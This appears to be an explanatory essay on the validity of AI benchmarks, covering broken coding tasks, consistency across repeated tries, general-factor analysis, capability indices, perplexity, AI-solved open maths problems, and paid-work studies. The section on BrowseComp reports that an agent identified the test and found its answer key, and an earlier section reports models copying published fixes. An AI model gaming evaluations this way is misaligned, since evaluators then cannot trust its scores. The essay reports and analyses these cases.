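Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automated filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. In one review, AI agents investigated each of these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the test). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that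 had passed the filter, so both may have missed some faults.

The auditors found overly strict tests, vague or misleading instructions, and tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%. Weak tests inflate scores, while the other faults usually lower them.

By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers were right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so even a model that solved every sound task must have earned at least 14.4 points from broken ones. Weak tests could account for at most 9.4 of those points, so at least five must have come from tasks whose tests or instructions should have made success difficult. The models may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code, which is a real programming skill, or they may have memorized the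 published fix. The engineers may also have wrongly labeled some tasks as broken.

There is some evidence that models found published fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both added notes about memorisation to their SWE-bench Pro scores but kept publishing them. He also criticises OpenAI for not saying which tasks its audits had found faulty. Without that list, outsiders can't check the auditors' judgements or recalculate old scores on the sound tasks. He proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results and, where part of a test is cleaner than the rest, a separate score for that part.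 This seems a modest request, since OpenAI had already done much of the work.

### An agent that identified its test

A model with web access can come across the answers during the test. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find facts that are hard to locate online. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking this test and had found the answer key.

Such cases were rare. In a run with several agents working together, Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions of all kinds among the test's 1,266 questions (0.9%). When the company removed the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still answered eight of the 11 correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged solutions, but only five held up, and Anthropic lowered its score from 82.62% to 82.07%.

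The effect on these scores was therefore tiny. However, Anthropic found the 11 cases in each run only after improving its detection software, and it may have missed others. Anyone comparing agents on a test like this has to rely on each developer to look for such solutions and correct the score.

### One try or many

Even a test with perfect questions and grading can mislead if each model gets only one try at each question. Suppose that two models both score 90%. The first always solves the same 90 questions out of 100 and always fails the other ten. The second has a 90% chance of solving any question each time it tries. If *p* is the chance of success on one try, then over *k* independent tries

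$$P(\text{at least one right}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all right}) = p^k$$

The first model answers 90% of the questions correctly on all four tries. The second answers almost every question correctly at least once, but only 66% correctly on all four. A user who needs dependable answers would much prefer the first, but a single-try score doesn't distinguish them.

A single run of a test can miss differences in how consistently current models solve problems. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol had overlapping confidence intervals. When the 25 problems were run three times, Astra solved all of them in every run, while Sol solved only 16 of them in every run.

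A single setup is also a poor guide to which questions are hard for a model. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave 15 models 2,365 school science questions in 32 setups, varying the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. It rated how reliably the difficulty of each question could be measured, with 1 being perfect. A single setup scored at most 0.65, while the average over all 32 scored at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

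### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google built Humanity's First Exam to measure this kind of consistency on easy questions. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them (four). Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

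*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on single tries. These five succeeded at least once in every family of questions but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right across all repeats and variants. The most consistent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. For the weakest model, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80.1 percentage points.

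Some of this fall is arithmetic. Four tries at each of four questions make 16 answers, and a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each one right would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The top models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. That is somewhat reassuring, because a user can learn to avoid a particular weakness, unlike random slips.

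The choice of questions also affects the result. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted questions with "shock value", where a leading model's failure would look absurd. Because the questions were selected this way, the models' error rate on the test is probably much higher than on easy questions in general. The test shows that these failures exist, but it doesn't measure how often users will meet them.

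The filter was fairly loose, though. Five models with four tries each gave 20 chances of an error, so a question that each model gets wrong only 2% of the time would have a 33% chance of being included. Some questions are probably there because of a single chance error, and these will look easy when they are tried again. This may be one reason single-try scores are so high on a test made of questions that models had missed. Newer models may be another, since the questions were filtered in May and June 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

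Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. That share depends on how many picture questions the test contains. A model that miscounts the steaming mugs may have misread the picture but reasoned correctly from that misreading. Most of the errors on this test are therefore evidence of unreliable vision, and only the remaining 27% bear directly on reasoning with text and symbols.

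## Correlations between benchmarks and the case for a general ability

A faulty or leaked test matters less if models rank similarly on many different tests, and to a large extent they do. Models that do well on mathematics problems tend to do well on programming and science questions too. Some researchers take this as a sign that benchmarks measure a general ability.

### Factor analysis on a small table

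The usual tool for studying such patterns is factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations between many tests. Suppose five models take three tests and get these made-up scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 65% | 55% | 70% |
| D | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| E | 90% | 85% | 85% |

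Mathematics has a correlation of 0.92 with both programming and science, and programming has a correlation of 0.68 with science. The analyst rescales the three columns to have the same spread, then finds the weighted sum of them that varies most from model to model. This sum, called the first principal component, captures 89% of the variance, so one number per model summarises most of the table. The other 11% is almost entirely the difference between programming and science, since B and D are better at programming and A and C are better at science.

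Principal component analysis, the method just described, only summarises scores. Factor analysis in the strict sense adds a model of where they come from. With a single factor, the rescaled score of model *i* on test *j* is

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

where *g* is the model's level on the factor, *λ* (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and *e* is whatever is specific to that test. If all *K* tests have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

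$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

so a large share is just another way of reporting high correlations.

### Spearman's inference and its critics

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying quantity, *g*, or general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later research, in which the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores. Different sets of tests give versions of *g* that correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts school results and job performance well.

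The dispute is over what causes the pattern. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological *g*, a single mental capacity that makes the scores correlate. Hardly anyone denies that psychometric *g* exists, but Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that correlations like these can arise without psychological *g*. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36, which gives a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6. The first principal component of ten such tests would explain 64% of the variance, even though none of the processes is general. A later theory holds that abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as a child develops, which would also make them correlate.

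### Studies of language models

The largest of the early studies is Ilić and Gignac (2023), *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, which covered 591 models and 12 tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and the tests' average loading on it was 0.81. A single factor fitted the data poorly, so the researchers added a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. They suggested calling the general factor achievement rather than intelligence. As Krakauer explains, they thought it resembled what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, and found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

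Later studies mostly agree on the size of the first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used Artificial Analysis's results for 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) got the same figure from eight tests in Danish. Krakauer's own analysis gives 90%, but only 19 models had scores on all five tests.

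The number of factors is less settled. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and found three, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three are larger than random data would produce. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks in six domains and found a creativity factor that explained 81.5% of the variance. After the researchers removed the variance that a measure of fluid reasoning could predict, the factor still explained 76.8% of the rest. They conclude that creativity is more than reasoning. That may be right, but an imperfect measure of reasoning would also leave much of any shared ability in the remaining variance.

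Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up. On four tests (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval), the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models specifically to reason. The 64% figure comes from only four models, and with that few, random numbers would give the first component about 60% on average. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

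A narrower range of ability could also lower the figure. Suppose that models' general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points and that each test adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 7 points. Two tests then have a correlation of 400/(400 + 49), or 0.89, and the first component of five tests explains 91% of the variance. Among models of similar strength, whose general ability has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation drops to 0.34 and the first component's share to 47%, even though the tests measure the same abilities. So a sample that runs from Llama 2 to o1 will show a strong general factor almost whatever the tests measure, while a handful of top models near the ceiling of GSM8K will show a weak one.

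### What else could make scores rise together

The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a proxy for model size, measured by the number of parameters. The same criticism applies to Ruan and colleagues (2024), who reduced many benchmark scores to a few principal components and used these to predict performance on other tasks. The thesis proposes a statistical model in which size affects several abilities and those abilities affect the scores, with some measurement error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard of open models, this statistical model did not need a dominant factor, described the data more simply than ordinary factor analysis, and predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than Ruan's method.

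This doesn't refute a general ability, because making a model larger might produce one. But it might equally improve many separate skills at once. A larger model trained on more text will know more law and more chemistry, even if learning law doesn't improve its chemistry. Correlations can't distinguish between these two explanations, but an experiment could do so by training a model further in one subject and testing whether it improves in others. The experiments with control benchmarks did something similar, with mixed results.

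Overlapping training data could have the same effect, including when it contains leaked test questions. Several models might all be able to solve 50% of new questions on any subject, but have memorised different shares of every test, from none to 80%, because some developers collected more of the web. Their scores would range from 50% to 90%, every test would rank them in the same order, and a single factor, memorisation, would explain all the variance. Nobody has shown that real models differ this much or this evenly across tests, and results on fresh tests are evidence against this scenario for the strongest models. Still, a strong general factor is not evidence against contamination.

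Practice on test tasks seems a less likely explanation for the correlations. It could produce them if developers who prepare their models heavily for one benchmark do the same for the others. But when Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave every model the same practice, the benchmarks agreed more closely, so unequal practice had apparently weakened the agreement.

The models are not independent cases either. Krakauer points out that psychologists sample people from a natural population, whereas developers build each model to improve on the last one and test it on benchmarks they already know. Many open models are also fine-tuned copies of a few originals. If 591 models came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.8 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 72 independent models. That would still be enough to show that scores correlate, but a factor could partly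 reflect the characteristics of a few popular families.

These studies therefore provide strong evidence for a psychometric factor in language models but only weak evidence for a single underlying capacity. Even if there is a single capacity, it might not be reasoning, because most of the tests mix reasoning with knowledge, and a factor drawn from them will too.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

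Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath, puts the correlations to practical use. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, so that people can compare models released years apart, even if the older model's tests are saturated and nobody ran the newer tests on it. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

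$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27% on it, and one with a capability of 150 should score 73%. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope, the second model should score 27%. The second model's scores link the two benchmarks, so the first model doesn't need to be tested on the harder one. A computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

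Epoch AI's index assumes that a single ability exists, so being able to calculate the index is not evidence for one. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, objects that some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. It extends the index to four abilities and cites an analysis in which Epoch AI found a second dimension among models and called it "Claudiness".

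Distances on the scale are also partly a convention. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the equation determines the other scores. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark data can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. A rise from 130 to 140 needn't be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the index to decide whether progress is speeding up, but not for someone who only wants to know which model is ahead.

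Small leads are uncertain when models are tested in different setups. Anthropic's internal version of the index gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4. But Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the public one, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

### Hardt on rankings

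The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the work on equal practice, thinks that a benchmark can rank models usefully even if its scores measure ability poorly. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) accepts most of the standard complaints: developers game the tests, models exploit quirks in the data, and results often fail to carry over to the real world. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He studies why they have driven progress despite these problems.

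Many benchmark faults affect every model alike, which partly explains why a flawed test can still rank models correctly. Suppose a test marks a random 10% of answers the wrong way round. A model that is right 80% of the time then scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better model is still ahead. Similarly, accuracy fell by more than 10 points on the rebuilt ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. A developer who only wanted to know which design to build on would have chosen correctly from either test.

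The argument requires a benchmark's faults to affect all models about equally, and language models break that condition. Developers of ImageNet models mostly trained them on the same published images. Language models are trained on different and largely secret collections of text, so one model may have had far more training than another on the kinds of task in a test. An article from Hardt's institute, also called *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, warns that this skews comparisons and threatens the validity of the rankings. This problem is the reason for the proposal to train every model on the relevant tasks before testing it.

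A sound ranking can also show only that one model is better than another at whatever the test measures, which is less than people usually want to claim. It can't show whether any of the models are reasoning.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that doesn't depend on test questions at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Testers take text that was not in the training data and note the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, the loss and the perplexity are

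$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4 (lower is better for both). A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Loss has several advantages as a measure of ability. It covers everything in the text instead of one kind of question, it doesn't saturate as readily as a benchmark, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. Du and colleagues (2024) also found evidence that it tracks ability under controlled conditions. Models of different sizes with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, as long as they shared the same training data, architecture and tokenizer.

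OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. 机器之心 notes that Epoch's index has not sped up as much. The two measures are therefore not interchangeable.

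The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart and the later model is far more capable. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later training, which the measure leaves out.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raised this objection first in Anthropic's reply on 4 December. The table lists each model's loss and its score on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so loss figures are comparable only within the same company.

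| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. The difference is due to reinforcement learning, which trained o1 and o3 to work through problems at length before answering. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

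This comparison is partly circular, because the index consists of benchmark scores and reinforcement learning often uses problems much like those in benchmarks. Part of the rise from 127 to 149 may therefore come from practice on similar problems. Practice probably doesn't explain most of the rise, since reasoning models also did much better on questions written after their training. Perplexity therefore fails to capture what was probably the largest improvement in reasoning during those years.

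Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough, so a developer near the limit would want its loss to look worse. It could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in a slightly unfamiliar format. None of these changes has to harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Making a model look worse on a capabilities index is harder, because the developer would have to sell a weaker model or lie about the results.

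If companies instead used loss to advertise their models, they would be tempted to lower it by training on text that closely resembles the test text, and contamination would again be a problem. Keeping the test text private, as OpenAI does with its code, makes this harder for competitors but prevents outsiders from checking the figures. A common public text would allow checks, and developers could correct for different tokens by measuring loss per byte, as *LLMs on the Line* (2025) does. However, the same study found that the relation between a model's losses on different texts depends mainly on its training data. Two developers' models could therefore rank in one order on code and the opposite order on legal documents, so someone would have to choose which text to use for the comparison.

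## Results outside benchmarks: unsolved problems and paid work

If a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, researchers can rule out memorisation of the answer without searching the training data or writing a matched set of new questions. Luck is also a poor explanation, since a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question but not a 60-page proof.

This argument holds only if the solution is correct and the problem was open. Lists of open problems can be out of date. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found published solutions he didn't know about. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but it hadn't solved the problems itself. A forgotten solution is much less likely for a famous problem that specialists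 have studied for decades.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ten points in a row, one unit apart, give nine such pairs. A 10-by-10 grid with the same spacing gives 180, because most points have four neighbours one unit away.

Placing the grid points closer together gives more pairs that are one unit apart. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, each point is one unit from the points five steps along its row or column, and also from those three steps in one direction and four in the other. A point far from the edge then has 12 partners instead of four. Larger grids with well-chosen spacing give each point even more partners, but if the number of pairs among *n* points is written as *n*^(1+*δ*), *δ* shrinks towards zero as the grid grows. Erdős conjectured that *δ* also shrinks towards zero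 for every other arrangement as the number of points grows.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, gives the exact result. There is a fixed number *ε* above zero, and a sequence of ever larger sets of points, such that

$$\text{number of unit distances} \ \ge\ n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

for every set in the sequence. The exponent therefore stays above 1 by a fixed amount, however large the sets become. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. Nine outside mathematicians also verified it, The Decoder reported. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) cited a 2005 book that calls this possibly the best-known problem in combinatorial geometry, so an overlooked solution is very unlikely.

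The proof used known mathematical tools, although their use on this problem appears to be new, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Several of the experts OpenAI consulted said a proof that Erdős was right would have been mathematically richer, since such proofs usually need new ideas. This is a fair reason to limit claims about the model's originality, but it isn't evidence against the model's ability to reason. Most human proofs also combine known tools, and choosing the right ones for an unfamiliar problem is a large part of the work.

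### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps made of polynomials. One such map sends each pair (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). It is easy to reverse, because an output (*u*, *v*) must have come from (*u* − *v*², *v*). The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small area near each point:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2y\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1\cdot 1 - 2y\cdot 0 = 1$$

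In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) states the conjecture that the map has a polynomial inverse if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. A non-zero determinant guarantees only that the map is reversible near each point. The map might still send two distant points to the same place, much as steps one full turn apart on a spiral staircase overlap when seen from above.

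A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture needs a polynomial map with a constant non-zero Jacobian determinant and two inputs that give the same output. Anyone can check both properties with algebra. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced such a map in three variables, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in every higher dimension. This does not settle the two-variable case.

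Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. A small anecdote also counts against recall. Cook (2026) reports in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that, a couple of days after the discovery, he asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. Mathematicians had written the same for decades, so a model relying on recall would have repeated it.

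### A count of solved problems

Both of these results are counterexamples, so a sceptic might suspect that AI is mainly good at finding those. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tested this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. AI, or people with heavy AI assistance, resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved in November with internal Claude models.

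Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The difference is too small to mean much. If there were 60 AI results, for example, the standard error of the AI share would be about 5 percentage points. But the figures contradict the idea that AI results are mostly counterexamples. So does a batch OpenAI released in October 2026, of which 21% were counterexamples, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

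The number of mentions measures a problem's fame rather than its difficulty, and it tends to be higher for problems in large fields. This has little effect on the main finding, because the same ranking applies to both the earlier decades and the recent months.

### What solved problems don't establish

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often a model fails, and companies seldom publish that figure. OpenAI's October release is a partial exception. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released papers on 372 of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or roughly 6% of the 4,000. It had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Even 6% is remarkable for problems that specialists had failed to solve, but the two rates show how much the figure depends on which problems a company chooses and what it counts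 as a solution.

Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, another proof-checking program. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider this normal in research mathematics.

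A model can also solve an open problem by recalling an idea, rather than the answer, from a paper that few people have read. Such recall is hard to detect. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results. Without the full working, outsiders can't easily tell which steps the model invented and which it adapted.

Many of the results come from models that the public can't use. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), an unreleased model produced the October results, nearly all of them with a single agent and a single prompt. Human guidance is therefore an unlikely explanation for those results, but they are only indirect evidence about the models OpenAI sells. Fable 5, which Alpöge used for the Jacobian counterexample, is a public model, but human guidance is harder to rule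 out in that case because a mathematician was working with it.

Success in mathematics also does not validate a particular model's score on a particular test. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved open problems when it scored 7.8% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3. Conversely, a model that can prove new theorems might have a programming score inflated by several points because its training data included published fixes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the new results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. These results refute the claim that language models can only recite, but measuring how reliably a given model reasons still requires systematic tests.

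### The Fields medallists' letter

Some mathematicians object to using open problems to test AI. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on 11 September 2026, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that models can now solve major problems in many fields, but write that the push to solve such problems "as a benchmark is detrimental to the science of mathematics".

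The signatories' main argument is close to a point about construct validity. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution reliably indicated new insight, which other mathematicians then simplified, taught and built on. The signatories call problem-solving "a tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that companies will pursue solutions and neglect understanding. They add that companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work.

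Tao also worries about the supply of good problems. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that AI users are mining them "in a non-renewable fashion", and that even a rumour about someone's research can set off a rush to solve the problem first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. The supply also matters to developers, because an open problem works as a fresh test only until someone publishes the solution.

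The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he thinks the letter treats conceptual understanding as the only proper goal, whereas many mathematicians, himself included, value understanding largely because it helps them solve problems.

*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have always used theorems they don't fully understand, so machine proofs give them more tools. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities have long rewarded people for publishing many papers. None of these replies disputes the letter's premise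 that models can solve important problems, and the disagreement is about whether this is good for mathematics.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Most users want help with their jobs rather than with theorems. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well models do job tasks. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in fields including law, finance and health care, and each requires the model to produce a finished piece of work, such as a legal brief, a care plan or a spreadsheet. Professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. According to *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, OpenAI published only 220 of the tasks to limit contamination.

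The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. Two equally good workers would each score slightly above 50%, because ties count for both. Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch with 47.6%, and by March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. Memorization probably doesn't explain this rise, because most tasks are secret and a good brief or care plan has no single correct wording.

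By contrast, AI agents did poorly on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animations, architectural plans and small games. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met this standard on six projects, or 2.5%.

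GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval but 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Memorisation can't easily explain this gap. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were longer, and many required video, 3D models or design software, which the agents of 2025 handled badly. Common faults included corrupted files, missing parts and poor-quality work. These agents are now more than a year old, so their scores on it are a poor guide to current models. The comparison still shows that two tests of paid work can give almost opposite impressions of the same model.

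### METR's studies of programmers

In early 2025, the evaluation organisation METR tested whether AI saved programmers time. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects that they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

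One of the main models in that trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved about 62% of SWE-bench Verified. A prediction of large time savings based on that score would have been wrong. But the benchmark measures whether a model can fix a bug alone, while the trial measured how much models helped experts who already knew the code. The developers also had to write prompts, wait for replies and correct the results.

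Newer tools seem to help more. In February 2026, METR reported that developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so METR thought its estimate probably understated the benefit.

METR also examined whether code that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough to use. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for problems from SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those, so their judgements were fairly noisy. METR therefore divided the approval rate for AI fixes by the rate for human fixes. If maintainers approved 34% of the AI fixes that passed the tests, for example, the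 adjusted rate would be 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. SWE-bench Verified also has faulty tests that reject good code, but in these cases the tests were too lenient. They check whether the code works, while maintainers also care whether it is readable, fits the rest of the project and is unlikely to cause problems later. Human contributors normally revise their code after a review, but the models couldn't, so the figure doesn't measure how useful they would be with that feedback. A rejected fix can still save time if someone can correct it quickly.

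### Why scores and outcomes differ

To establish predictive validity in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, researchers would need benchmark scores and measured outcomes for many models. The studies of paid work each cover too few models or tools to give a reliable correlation, but they do show that a score can't be read as a success rate at work. If maintainers rejected half of the fixes that passed the tests, a model that passes 80% of programming tests would produce acceptable code only 40% of the time. Scores may still be useful for ranking models, since a model that fails the tests is unlikely to write code that maintainers accept.

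Unclear instructions are one cause of the gap between benchmark scores and results in paid work. A benchmark question usually contains everything needed to answer it, while a client may leave out the purpose of a document or who will read it. When OpenAI cut GDPval's prompts to less than half their length, GPT-5 had to work out the missing context and did worse. An experienced employee could have asked a question or remembered what the client wanted last time.

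A project's unwritten conventions have a similar effect. Maintainers may reject working code that breaks even one of them. Someone who has worked on the project for years will know these conventions.

Realistic tests are also expensive, which limits how many outcomes researchers can measure. Huxiu cites an estimate by Nick Heiner, an engineer at Surge AI, that a set of 1,000 programming tasks for agents takes 60 hours of skilled work per task. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, the set costs about $15 million. He expects about a third of the tasks to need replacing every year, which would add about $5 million annually.

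A poor result on paid work is therefore weak evidence that a model memorised its benchmark. Researchers could test the other explanations by giving the model the project's conventions in writing and letting it revise its code after a review. If maintainers then accepted most of the fixes, missing information would have been the main cause of the poor result. If the code worked on old bug reports but not on equally difficult new ones, memorisation would be the better explanation.
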